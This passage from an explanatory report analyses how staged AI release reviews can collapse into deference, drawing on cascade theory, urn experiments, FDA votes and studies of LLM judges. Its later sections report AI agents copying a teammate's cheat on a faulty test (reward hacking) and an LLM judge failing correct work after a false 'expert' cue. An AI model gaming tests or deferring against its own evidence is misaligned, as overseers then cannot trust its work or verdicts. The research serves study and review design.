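| 2: Ben | 16:1 | 64:1, approve | 4:1, hold |
| 3: Carla | 64:1 | 256:1, approve | 16:1, approve |
| 4: Dina | 64:1 | 256:1, approve | 16:1, approve |
| 5: the board | 64:1 | 256:1, approve | 16:1, approve |

Ana and Ben approve only if their signals are good, so Carla can infer both signals from their verdicts. Their two approvals put her odds at 64:1 before she looks at her own signal. A bad signal would lower them to 16:1, which is still above 9:1, so she approves either way. Dina therefore learns nothing from Carla's approval and also starts from 64:1. From the third stage on, reviewers defer to the first two approvals whatever their own signals show.

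An unsafe model gets through if Ana and Ben both misread it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The figure stays at 4% however many stages the company adds. A company with five stages that multiplied their miss rates together would expect 0.03%.

If releasing an unsafe model is only three times as bad as holding a safe one, the cascade starts one stage earlier. A bad signal leaves Ben at 4:1, which is now high enough to approve, so he approves whatever his signal and 20% of unsafe models pass. If it is 20 times as bad, Ana needs odds above 20:1, and even a good signal takes her only to 16:1. She holds every model, and the company releases nothing. With these starting odds and signals, at most two stages use their own signals, however bad an unsafe release is relative to holding a safe model.

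The cascade does not depend much on the example's exact numbers. If the starting odds are 8:1, the threshold is 9:1 and signals are only 60% accurate, it still begins at the third stage. But more unsafe models get through, because Ana and Ben now both miss 16% of them.

### What a veto changes

In the original cascade models, people keep choosing after someone rejects. Later people may therefore see a mixed record in which opposing choices cancel out, and then they go back to using their own signals. In a chain of vetoes, the first hold ends the review, so a later reviewer sees only files that everyone before them approved, and only a cascade of approval can form.

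In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues described the opposite case, a cascade of rejections, using their own paper as the example. An author submits a paper to a second journal only if the first has rejected it, and a referee who learns of earlier rejections will lean towards another. Only rejections can cascade, because an acceptance ends the process. In a later survey, they cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them.

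Vetoes also raise the share of safe models among those that reach a late stage. Of the models that reach Carla, 64 in every 65 are safe. If she held every model that gave her a bad signal, she would hold about 21% of the models she reviews, and about 94% of those holds would be mistakes. Deferring to Ana and Ben therefore seems sensible to her, and it is sensible by the company's own estimate of the costs.

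### Reviewers who think about later stages

Ana may take into account that the board, not she, has the last word on Larch. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) compares voting in turn with voting all at once, starting from the point that a vote matters only if it changes the result. Where everyone has a veto, Ana's approval matters only if the other four also approve, so she should ask what she would want to happen to Larch if they all did.

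Ben should ask the same question. Hearing that Ana approved then gives him no new information, because he was already reasoning as if she had. Dekel and Piccione proved that under a unanimity rule the order of voting makes essentially no difference. Any equilibrium under one order (a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own) is also an equilibrium under every other order, including a simultaneous vote. The proof excludes cases in which nothing could ever pass.

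If Carla reasons in this way, the order of review does not explain her deference. Hiding the earlier approvals from her will not change her verdict, because she will still assume that her hold matters only if everyone else approves. Hiding the approvals could help only if the company then pooled the reviewers' signals instead of counting vetoes.

Dekel and Piccione also worked out the best equilibrium for voters who share a goal and each receive one of two signals. They considered only strategies in which a good signal never makes a voter less likely to approve. In the best equilibrium, some voters may follow their signals while the rest vote the same way whatever they find. For Larch, at a threshold of 9:1, their result has two reviewers following their signals and three approving regardless, the same split the cascade produced. An example with 1,000 models, 800 of them safe, shows why,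 with losses measured in units of one safe model held back.

| Reviewers who follow their own signals | Unsafe models released | Safe models held | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 160 | 520 |
| 2 | 8 | 288 | 360 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 390 | 405 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 538 | 538 |

Every extra veto stops some unsafe models but also many safe ones. Five reviewers who all trusted their own signals would leave the company slightly worse off than one reviewer alone. So if reviewers can share only their verdicts, and each has a veto, it is better for later reviewers to defer. The company then wastes the evidence of three of the five reviewers.

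Thinking ahead matters most when the company is very afraid of an unsafe release. At a threshold of 20:1, Ana held every model when she believed her decision was final. If she knows that two more reviewers will follow their own signals, she can approve at 16:1, because Larch will be released only if they approve too. In the best equilibrium, three reviewers use their signals, and the company releases 51% of safe models and 0.8% of unsafe ones, up from none. At a threshold of 3:1, only one reviewer uses their signal.

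Some equilibria are worse. At 9:1, all five reviewers could approve whenever they get a good signal and about 38% of the time when they get a bad one. No stage collapses, since each reviewer's verdict still depends partly on what they find. But 3.3% of unsafe models pass, only 52% of safe ones do, and the total cost is 446. This partial deference by all five reviewers gives a worse result than having two who never defer and three who always do.

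Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these assumptions. A reviewer asked whether a model is safe enough will tend to answer that question directly, as if their decision were final. But it is hard to forget that four more people will check. Economists have used laboratory experiments to test whether people reason like this. The theorem covers only what people can learn from votes. Dekel and Piccione accept that if voters share a goal and can communicate with little effort, talking would easily solve the problem.

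### Passing on the evidence

The cascade began because Dina could see Carla's approval but not her bad signal. Suppose instead that each reviewer records their signal in the file. Carla still approves at 16:1, but Dina now starts from 16:1 instead of 64:1. If Dina's signal is also bad, the odds drop to 4:1 and she holds the model.

People often pass on only some of their reasons, and especially leave out those they got from someone else. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their survey that this can be enough to bring wrong cascades back. In one version of the model they describe, each person sees all earlier choices and the signal of the person immediately before them. Wrong cascades still form, and some last forever.

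The same thing happens in the review of Larch. Dina sees Carla's bad signal and can act on it. The fifth reviewer sees Dina's signal but not Carla's, and by then the run of approvals outweighs any two bad signals. The table shows the share of unsafe models that pass every stage, assuming each reviewer again decides as if theirs were the final decision.

| Number of stages | Only verdicts in the file | Verdicts and the previous reviewer's signal | Verdicts and all earlier signals |
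|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 4% | 1.4% | 0.15% |

The company releases only slightly fewer safe models when the file contains the full record. With ten stages, it releases 60% of them, compared with 64% when the file contains only verdicts.

A long written report nominally puts a company in the last column, but somebody has to read it. The survey considers a case where people can ask a predecessor for the reasoning behind a choice, but asking takes a small, fixed amount of effort. Wrong cascades are possible again, because at some point asking is no longer worth the effort and people follow the predecessor instead. Reading a long report takes the same kind of effort.

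The effort a review takes also affects whether there is any new evidence to pass on. Nothing Carla could find would change her own verdict, so her signal is useful only to Dina. If examining Larch takes any time, Carla has no reason of her own to do it. The last column assumes that she will still investigate carefully and write down any doubt, even though she will overrule it. A company can require this, but it should not expect her to do it unprompted.

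Even then, a full record prevents only a cascade. A flawed test would still mislead every stage that relies on it.

### Graded verdicts

Carla could reveal her signal without describing any evidence if she had to state her odds. "Approve, 16:1" and "approve, 256:1" are the same decision, but Dina can tell from the odds which signal Carla received. In theory, there is no cascade if people's choices respond to every small change in what they believe.

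A few extra grades may not be enough, however. In one example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the truth is either 0 or 1, signals are 70% accurate, and each person's loss is the square of the distance between their answer and the truth. If people can answer only 0 or 1, the first person follows their signal and the second can learn from it. If people can also answer ½, the first person chooses ½ whatever their signal, because the expected loss is 0.25 instead of 0.30, and everyone else copies them. Moving from three possible answers to five cuts the typical error of the final consensus from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if signals are only 51% accurate, even 49 possible answers are no better than three.

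A middle verdict in a release review could have the same effect. If "approve with extra monitoring" is always available, a mildly worried reviewer and a mildly confident one may both choose it, and reviewers at the next stage cannot tell them apart. Asking for more tests is different, because it produces new evidence. A long report usually contains finer judgements than the verdict it supports, but a later reviewer who sees only that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found a threshold not crossed cannot tell how close the decision was.

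### Signals of unlimited strength

A signal about Larch can change the odds by at most a factor of four, so it is "bounded". *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows that when signals are bounded, people can settle on the wrong choice and stay there. They eventually settle on the right choice if signals are "unbounded", meaning that however confident the crowd has become, somebody might still receive a signal strong enough to overturn its view.

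Smith and Sørensen also found that everyone can settle on the same choice without being in a cascade. If signals are bounded but vary in strength, each person might still act on a strong enough contrary signal. As agreement builds up, that signal has to be stronger, and signals that strong can become so rare that the group never corrects a wrong choice. A board in this position has not collapsed into deference in the strict sense, but it may approve every model it reviews.

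Evidence that a model is dangerous can probably be more conclusive than evidence that it is safe. A tester who watches a model carry out a dangerous task has nearly conclusive proof that it can, while no set of reassuring results is as strong a proof that it can't. This helps in a chain of vetoes, because only an alarming signal is needed to break a run of approvals.

But the theorem concerns what happens eventually, and a company has only a handful of stages. Suppose that each reviewer after Ben has a 5% chance of finding conclusive proof against an unsafe model. With three such reviewers, the share of unsafe models that pass falls from 4% to 3.4%. Halving it would take about 14 reviewers. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no data could distinguish extremely rare decisive signals from ones that never occur.

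A reviewer who tests the model can find an alarming result that nobody expected, but one who reads a report can find such a result only if an earlier reviewer found and included it, or if the report has enough detail to reveal a serious mistake.

### Better-informed reviewers late in the chain

A cascade is easier to break than a long run of approvals suggests. The odds on Larch stay at 64:1 whether three people have approved it or thirty, because the approvals after Ben's added no information. For a late reviewer with 88% accuracy, a bad signal would bring the odds just below 9:1, so they would hold the model. If this reviewer came third, the share of unsafe models that pass would drop from 4% to about 0.5%.

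Public information can have a similar effect. If an outside laboratory publishes a bad result on Larch that is no more accurate than one reviewer's signal, the odds fall from 64:1 to 16:1. That alone does not stop the release, but the next reviewer will now hold Larch if their own signal is also bad. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that even a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can break a long-lasting cascade.

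All this depends on reviewers realising how little information the later approvals add. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss correlation neglect, the bias of treating other people's choices as independent when they are not. A tenth reviewer who took nine approvals of Larch for nine good signals would put the odds at about a million to one in Larch's favour. That reviewer would stay well above the threshold even after a bad signal with 99.9% accuracy. In models with this bias, people become more certain of a mistake the longer the agreement lasts.

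A well-informed reviewer is much less useful as a check if they go first. Suppose Ana's accuracy rises from 80% to 92%. Her approval now raises the odds to 46:1, and a bad signal lowers them only to 11.5:1 for Ben, so the cascade starts with him. Only Ana's judgement counts, and the share of unsafe models that pass rises from 4% to 8%. The company is still better off by its own reckoning, because it now releases 92% of safe models instead of 64%. But improving the first stage has made things worse if the company's main concern is to stop unsafe releases.

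Release reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run in this less favourable order, with specialists first and directors last. A long report does not reverse the order, because its readers seldom end up knowing more than its writers. An outside evaluator who runs new tests late in the process could, at least for the risks those tests cover.

A late reviewer can also break the cascade by being more cautious. If Carla needed odds of 20:1 while everyone else needed 9:1, she would hold Larch on a bad signal, and only 0.8% of unsafe models would pass. Her colleagues would have to know about her higher standard to interpret her approval correctly. Smith and Sørensen found that when people have different preferences, learning can stall even while everyone keeps acting on their own signals, because they can no longer draw a clear conclusion from past choices.

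### Whether a summary is evidence or a verdict

Most senior reviewers will rely on a summary of the findings. The more the summary changes when the findings do, the better it protects against a cascade. Carla's approval is uninformative because she would have given it after either signal. A summary has the same weakness if its author would have written the same words after somewhat worse results.

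A study of Larch could be summarised in two ways. The first is "Larch gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons." The second is "Novices with Larch completed four of ten steps, novices with a search engine completed three, and each group had 12 people." The first summary would probably be the same if the gap had been zero steps or two, so it gives the board little more to work with than the word "approve". From the second, the board can see that Larch may have helped slightly and that the study was too small to settle the matter. It could then use its own judgement to approve Larch or ask for a larger study.

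Someone who has decided to approve a model will naturally summarise the reasons for approving it, and doubts that did not change the decision are the easiest thing to leave out. Those doubts are the information that gets lost in a cascade. The internal criticism that Anthropic sends its board can preserve them, as long as it includes objections the officers overruled.

Summaries of summaries are even riskier. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model in which each person sees only the previous choice, sees it imperfectly, and must spend money or effort to gather their own evidence. Errors build up from one person to the next until someone decides that new evidence is worth gathering. In a company, that person would be a director who stops reading briefings and asks to see the test results.

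A short summary with a recommendation probably works more like a verdict, even with the full report attached, because a busy reader may go no further. A company could test its own summaries with little effort by adding a worrying but not decisive result to an old file and having someone who does not know about the change summarise the new version. If readers cannot tell which summary came from the worse file, later stages are getting a verdict.

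## Laboratory experiments on judging in sequence

Cascades are hard to detect in a working organisation because an observer can see reviewers' decisions but not their private signals. In laboratory experiments, economists give each participant a signal, so they can tell when someone sets it aside to agree with others.

### Guessing the urn

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt ran a game that many later experiments copied. The experimenter secretly chooses one of two urns, with equal odds. Urn A contains two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B contains two marked "b" and one marked "a". Six people take turns, in random order, to draw a ball from the chosen urn in private, put it back, and announce which urn they think it is. Each person hears the earlier announcements before guessing and earns money for a correct guess.

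A single draw matches the right urn two times out of three. If the first two people both follow their draws and announce A, the odds on urn A are 4 to 1. A third person who draws a "b" should halve those odds to 2 to 1 and still announce A, and everyone after that should also announce A, whatever they draw. About one cascade in five should be wrong, because two misleading draws (a 1/9 chance) are a quarter as likely as two accurate ones (4/9).

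People mostly behaved this way. In 56 rounds, the early guesses made it rational for someone to ignore a contrary draw, and cascades formed in 41 of those rounds (73%). In some of these cascades, people settled on the wrong urn.

It is less clear that people made these guesses by weighing the odds. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested this and found little support for rational updating. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. The two accounts are easy to confuse because they usually predict the same guess. They differ only when someone's draw contradicts an established run of earlier guesses, and those are the cases that matter for a release review.

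Most players in these games are students. Professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, when compared with students, joined fewer reverse cascades, in which the group settles on the wrong answer. Experience of judging under uncertainty may therefore offer some protection, though traders get much quicker feedback on their mistakes than people who review AI models.

### Do people follow others too little?

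*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments of this kind. Players make mistakes, so an earlier guess is weaker evidence than the theory assumes. To account for this, Weizsäcker calculated how often each choice was correct in each situation that players faced.

On average, players contradicted their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2:1, whereas someone who only wants to be right would do so at any odds above 1:1. When following others was the better choice, most players did not do it. In a working version of the paper, Weizsäcker estimated that they earned 53% of the possible payoffs in those situations, barely more than they would have made by choosing at random. The third person in Anderson and Holt's game, holding a "b" after two announcements of A, faces odds of 2:1 in theory, so an average player in that position could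 choose either A or B.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected to its method of estimating the odds. The experimenters had told players how reliable the signals were, but Weizsäcker's method estimated that reliability afresh from the draws in the experiment. Luck can badly distort such an estimate in situations that few players reached. The comment shows the size of the problem with a model of players who judge the odds correctly but sometimes slip. These players followed others 88% of the time when following was right, but Weizsäcker's method put the figure at 61%, so it could find a bias in players who had none.

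Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. About 95% of their data overlapped with Weizsäcker's.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one's own signal is wrong at which half of players abandon it (rational value: 50%) | 68% | 61% |
| The same figure as odds | about 2:1 | about 1.6:1 |
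| How often players followed others when they should | 44% | 60% |

People still favoured their own signals, but less strongly. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. When they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss would also have earned more than half of that amount. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same economists found hardly any bias towards people's own signals.

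The size of the bias toward one's own signal could decide whether a release review collapses. Carla, the third reviewer of Larch, approved at 16:1 despite a bad signal, because she needed only 9:1. If she had demanded twice the usual odds before overruling her own signal, as Weizsäcker's average player did, she would have needed 18:1 and held the model. If her colleagues knew this about her, the cascade would start with the fourth reviewer instead of the third, and 0.8% of unsafe models would pass instead of 4%. But at the 1.6:1 that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found, she would need only about 14:1 and would still approve. Applying these laboratory results to a release review is a stretch, because urn players lose the same amount from either mistake.

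Stubbornness also makes cascades less stable. When economists ran the urn game with lines of up to 40 people, cascades tended to break, form again, and correct themselves over time. A company's safety review has too few stages to benefit much from that.

### Changing what people earn for

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, kept the urn game but varied what players were paid for. When players earned money only for their own correct guesses, as in the experiments described so far, cascades appeared as they had for Anderson and Holt. When players earned money if the majority of the group guessed correctly, cascades became much rarer. When players earned more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, cascades were substantial.

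The drop in copying under majority pay makes sense. In the ordinary game, the herd externality Banerjee described doesn't reduce the copier's own pay, because hiding one's signal only hurts later players. When everyone's pay depends on the group's success, honestly reporting one's own signal becomes more valuable, and people do it more often without being told to be independent.

Rewarding reviewers for the quality of the final decision may not be enough when each of them holds a veto. A majority can outvote a mistaken dissenter, but a single mistaken veto blocks approval. With vetoes, Dekel and Piccione's theory implies that people who share a goal may do better if some of them approve whatever they find. The result on paying people to conform applies more readily to company reviews. In Scharfstein and Stein's model of reputational herding, a reviewer gains a better reputation by agreeing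 with a colleague, and so has an incentive to conform even without a contract that pays for it.

Judging in sequence can also have advantages. *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing of Voting Mechanisms* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2007) compared groups who voted at the same time with groups who voted in turn. Voting cost money, and people could abstain. The groups who voted in turn made better use of their members' information, and in some conditions were more efficient overall, because later voters could see whether their votes were still needed. But early voters bore more of the cost.

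A later reviewer who does less because colleagues have already done the work is in a similar position to those late voters. This does save effort, as long as the early work was good and everyone knows who did it.

### Looking at the evidence or at other people

Players in urn experiments get a private signal without effort, but a release reviewer has to read a long report or run a test to get one, and may prefer to learn what colleagues think. In one laboratory game, people had to choose between drawing a private signal and seeing the guesses of earlier players. Most chose to see the guesses more often than was in their interest.

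This is compatible with the finding that people give their own signals too much weight. People are reluctant to abandon evidence they already hold, but when they still have to gather it, they tend to find out what others did instead. A release reviewer starts out having to gather evidence, so the urn experiments probably overstate how independent reviewers are.

However, seeing what others chose can help even when it adds no information. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov and colleagues gave people a shared set of data and had them make repeated decisions. Some could also see others' choices, which contained no information beyond what was in the data. They made the best decision more often, probably because some people read data better than others, and the rest can benefit by copying them.

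A director who struggles with a technical report in a release review may be in the same position. A specialist's verdict could correct the director's misreading of the evidence, but only if the director can tell who reads the evidence well. That is easier after many repeated decisions than after a few releases a year.

### Agreeing against plain evidence

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people follow a group even when the evidence against it is clear. In his main study, 123 students each joined a group that judged which of three lines matched a fourth. The other members were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. Students gave that answer on about 37% of those trials, while people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group's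 wrong answer.

When Asch had one member of the group give the correct answer, students made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one member chose a line that was further off than the majority's, so hearing somebody disagree, even wrongly, was enough for most students to say what they saw.

In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with 210 people, each grouped with five actors. The error rate was 33%, close to Asch's result seven decades earlier. When they paid people for correct answers, it fell to 25%. People also moved towards the group's opinion on political statements, which have no correct answer.

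An information cascade does not explain this well, because the students had strong evidence of their own. At least some of them went along with the group to avoid the discomfort of standing alone, and money reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The groups had no bosses and the students had no careers at stake, so a company can expect some of this pressure even before bosses and career concerns add to it.

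Even so, most answers were correct. People went along with a unanimous group of strangers on about a third of the trials, which is far from a collapse into deference. The variant with a dissenter is harder to apply to staged reviews. When each reviewer has a veto, late reviewers see only approvals, unless an adviser without a veto has objected and the company has passed the objection on.

### Language models that see an earlier verdict

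AI developers also use language models to grade other models' test answers. These graders can adopt an earlier verdict too, and they are much easier to experiment on than a board of directors, because researchers can give the same model the same evidence hundreds of times, with and without the verdict.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score". The researchers drew that score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

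Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw a prior score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, which cut the share of texts it passed by 22 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points, which cut its share by 14. The effect was smallest for code review, at about 0.05 points across all models. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, seeing a prior score lowered the score it gave, and the exact value of the prior score hardly mattered.

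All of these prior scores were failing ones, so they show how a bad verdict can lower the next one, whereas a release reviewer usually sees a good verdict. A second experiment used messages that a company had checked for compliance with its rules, and treated human labels as correct. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label.

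The researchers also attached wrong labels to 219 messages that the classifier had judged correctly. All of these messages broke the rules to some degree, and some of the wrong labels marked them as compliant. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it switched to the wrong label on 17 (about 10%).

This deference is only partial. In nine out of ten cases where its own verdict was correct, GPT-4.1 kept that verdict or at least did not adopt the wrong label. The loss of corrections is more worrying for a review, because a second judge is there to find the first judge's errors, and seeing the earlier label made it about half as good at finding them.

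Simple instructions had mixed results. A warning to disregard earlier scores eliminated the loss of accuracy on the company's messages. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the warning with numerical scores on only one text, where it did not reduce the shift. Asking the model to reason step by step on that text increased the shift by about half.

An AI judge can defer to an earlier opinion even after checking the facts itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model that judged whether an AI agent had correctly moved a database. The judge had access to the system and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. With no earlier opinion, it scored the work at 0.99. When it also saw a false warning from an "expert" pre-screening, it scored the same work at 0.70 and failed it. Because the warning was presented as coming from an expert, this example is closer to deference to authority than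 the urn games are.

Verdicts on other cases can also influence a decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied both the facts of earlier cases and the decisions recorded for them. It found that a strong earlier case makes the present one look worse by comparison, but a record of approval makes another approval more likely.

### Long chains of models

Small influences can add up when many models judge in turn. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. In the original experiment, people in several separate online markets chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and in most of the markets they could see how often others had downloaded each one. Songs that got an early lead tended to keep it, and different songs became the most popular in different markets.

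The new version used 13 language models and 168,480 simulated listeners, who read lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Each group of listeners used a single model. Seeing the running totals moved the models' choices away from the ones they made independently. The average shift, measured as the divergence between the two distributions of choices, was about nine times as large as in people when songs appeared in random order and four times as large when the most popular came first.

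People also recovered better than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human markets, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than early ones did. Hashemi and colleagues found no consistent movement in either direction among the models. But the comparison is rough, because people listened to music and models read words. Choosing a song also has no right answer, so a listener who follows the crowd does not miss a danger, as a safety reviewer might.

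More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level when the most popular songs came first, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Newer models are already in use, and the trend suggests they would do better on this task.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that larger models corrected a smaller share of errors when models assessed applications in a chain. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The paper proposes that capable models are harder to contradict because the reasons they write sound authoritative.

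The two results may both be right. Hashemi and colleagues' listeners saw only a number beside each title, and a capable model can discount a number. In the chains, each model passed on its judgement in words, which is closer to a release review, where a late reviewer gets a persuasive report. When an early model wrote a hedge such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later models treated it as a sign of risk and denied 23% more applications than they did with neutral wording. A written doubt can therefore influence later reviewers, although in this case the later models may have exaggerated it.

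Judges in a chain can also agree often without deferring to one another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested panels of models that voted separately. Both single-model and mixed-model panels were less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors had been independent. Stronger judges were less biased, but one of the best still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. To measure how much of the agreement in a chain comes from deference, researchers have to compare it with how much the same models agree when they judge alone.

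### Cheating that spreads among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how AI agents respond to a colleague's misconduct. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

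In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the effect varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

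These agents were workers copying a colleague's method, so the 94% figure does not measure how often reviewers defer. The experiment that included a reviewer is fairly reassuring, because the AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But that reviewer had no earlier approval to defer to. Also, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although the record nearly always marked it as rejected.

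Two of Vaid's other results come closer to a release review, because they concern the approval itself. In one, the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still followed an approval that the system had withdrawn. In the other, an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

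### From urns to release reviews

People can form cascades simply by inferring information from others' choices. Players with no boss, no reputation and no reason to please anyone copied their predecessors in most of the rounds where, in theory, they should have. But inference alone seems too weak to make staged reviews collapse into deference reliably. Even on Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' more favourable estimate, people stuck to their own signals 40% of the time when they should have followed others. When a reviewer does this, the stage still adds information, because its verdict depends partly on what the reviewer found.

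Paying participants to conform sustained cascades, while paying them for the group's accuracy reduced cascades. Social pressure led people to contradict even what they could see. There is less experimental evidence on authority. A language model given a false "expert" cue can defer to the claimed authority over its own findings, but the urn players were equals, so we cannot infer from their behaviour how a specialist treats a chief executive's approval.

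Some features of the urn game make people look more independent than release reviewers are likely to be. Each player knows that everyone's ball is equally informative. A director knows that the testers had weeks with the model, which is a good reason to trust them more, but doesn't know exactly how reliable they are. Players also get their evidence without effort, while a reviewer may never gather any of their own.

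Other features make deference less likely in safety reviews than in the experiments. Players hear only "A" or "B" and can't ask why, whereas reviewers can read the reasons and request more tests. A reviewer who finds a dangerous ability has far stronger evidence than a single ball provides. Reviewers also have a professional duty to object, and most of them care about the outcome for reasons beyond a small payment.

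In the urn game, each player puts the ball back, so the draws are independent. Reviewers who all read the same test report are in effect sharing one draw. The game also continues after a player disagrees, whereas a chain of vetoes stops at the first one. An experiment closer to a release review would make players pay for their draws, put one player in charge of the others, and end the round at the first objection.

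## Staged expert review in medicine, science, aviation and intelligence

Players in an urn game lose a small payment when they guess wrong, but experts who advise on new drugs or check aircraft safety have trained for years, and their mistakes can kill people. Researchers have measured how far experts follow each other's verdicts in drug approval and scientific review. In aviation and intelligence, some of the most detailed evidence comes from official inquiries into single failures.

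### Voting on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. For difficult cases, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts for advice. The committee usually meets in public for a day, hears from the company and the agency's staff, discusses the evidence, and votes on set questions, such as whether the drug is safe. The FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's advice, but it followed 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 of these meetings.

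Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in the order they were sitting. When a committee considered the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the doctor who had to go first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Going last was easier, and *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) quotes an expert who voted last on an arthritis drug in 2001 and remarked that "my vote won't swing the balance".

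The FDA then asked members to vote at the same time, first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. It explained why in *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), which cites Banerjee's paper on herding. The agency worried that a run of similar votes might sway later voters, "perhaps even subconsciously", and that a passionate audience could make this worse. It ruled out secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion, so members still state their votes publicly after everyone has voted.

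Unanimous votes became much less common after committees switched to simultaneous voting. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, examined 10,466 votes on 813 questions and found that committees were unanimous on 48% of questions before the switch and 29% after it. Urfalino and Costa found a smaller fall, from 45% to 36%, in a smaller sample. But in that sample, the share of votes with a majority of at least three quarters, including unanimous votes, hardly changed (69% before and 71% after), so simultaneous voting seems to have produced a few more dissenters there without making committees much more divided.

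Unanimity may have fallen because the later questions were harder, so the fall does not prove that members had been herding. To separate herding from other causes, Newham and Midjord built a statistical model of how members vote. In the model, each member has a private signal about the right answer and votes yes if the probability that yes is correct exceeds a personal standard of proof. Some members rely only on their own signal, while others, called herd types, also consider earlier votes.

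Newham and Midjord used the votes after 2007, when members could not copy each other, to estimate how accurate and how cautious members are. Using those estimates, they looked for the share of herd types that would best explain the exact order of yes and no votes in the earlier period. They then simulated committees under both procedures and counted the votes that changed when members could see earlier ones. They did this twice, once assuming that herd types realise some of the people before them were herding too, and once assuming that they don't.

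| | Herd types allow for herding by others | Herd types take every vote at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members who are herd types | 48% (standard deviation 4 points) | 52% (standard deviation 4 points) |
| Votes changed, if yes and no start out equally likely | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Votes changed, if yes starts out 80% likely | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| Unanimous outcomes at even odds, voting in turn | 25% | 27.5% |
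| Unanimous outcomes at even odds, voting together | 9% | 10.6% |

About half of the experts paid attention to earlier votes, but this changed only about 9% of votes, so these committees were far from collapsing into deference. When experts did consider earlier votes, their own signals usually either agreed with those votes or were strong enough to outweigh them.

Changing only 9% of votes nearly tripled the share of unanimous outcomes in the simulation, because a single dissenting vote prevents unanimity. If reviewers at successive stages in an AI company can each veto a model, a modest amount of deference could likewise remove many of the lone objections that the process depends on.

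The 9% figure is less certain than the share of herd types because it comes from simulations and Newham and Midjord give no margin of error for it. An earlier version of their work, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), similarly found that 46% of members considered earlier votes and 17% of those changed their own, which makes about 8% of all votes. The estimates also suggest that temporary members are more often herd types than regular ones (55% versus 38%), though the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

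In a summary of the results, Newham and Midjord note that runs of copied votes formed in both the correct and the incorrect direction, so herding did not always do harm. The incorrect runs were rare, but they are why simultaneous voting performed better. Its advantage was greatest when members had poor information, which fits the earlier argument that deference is most dangerous in borderline cases.

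### Did the voting or the discussion change?

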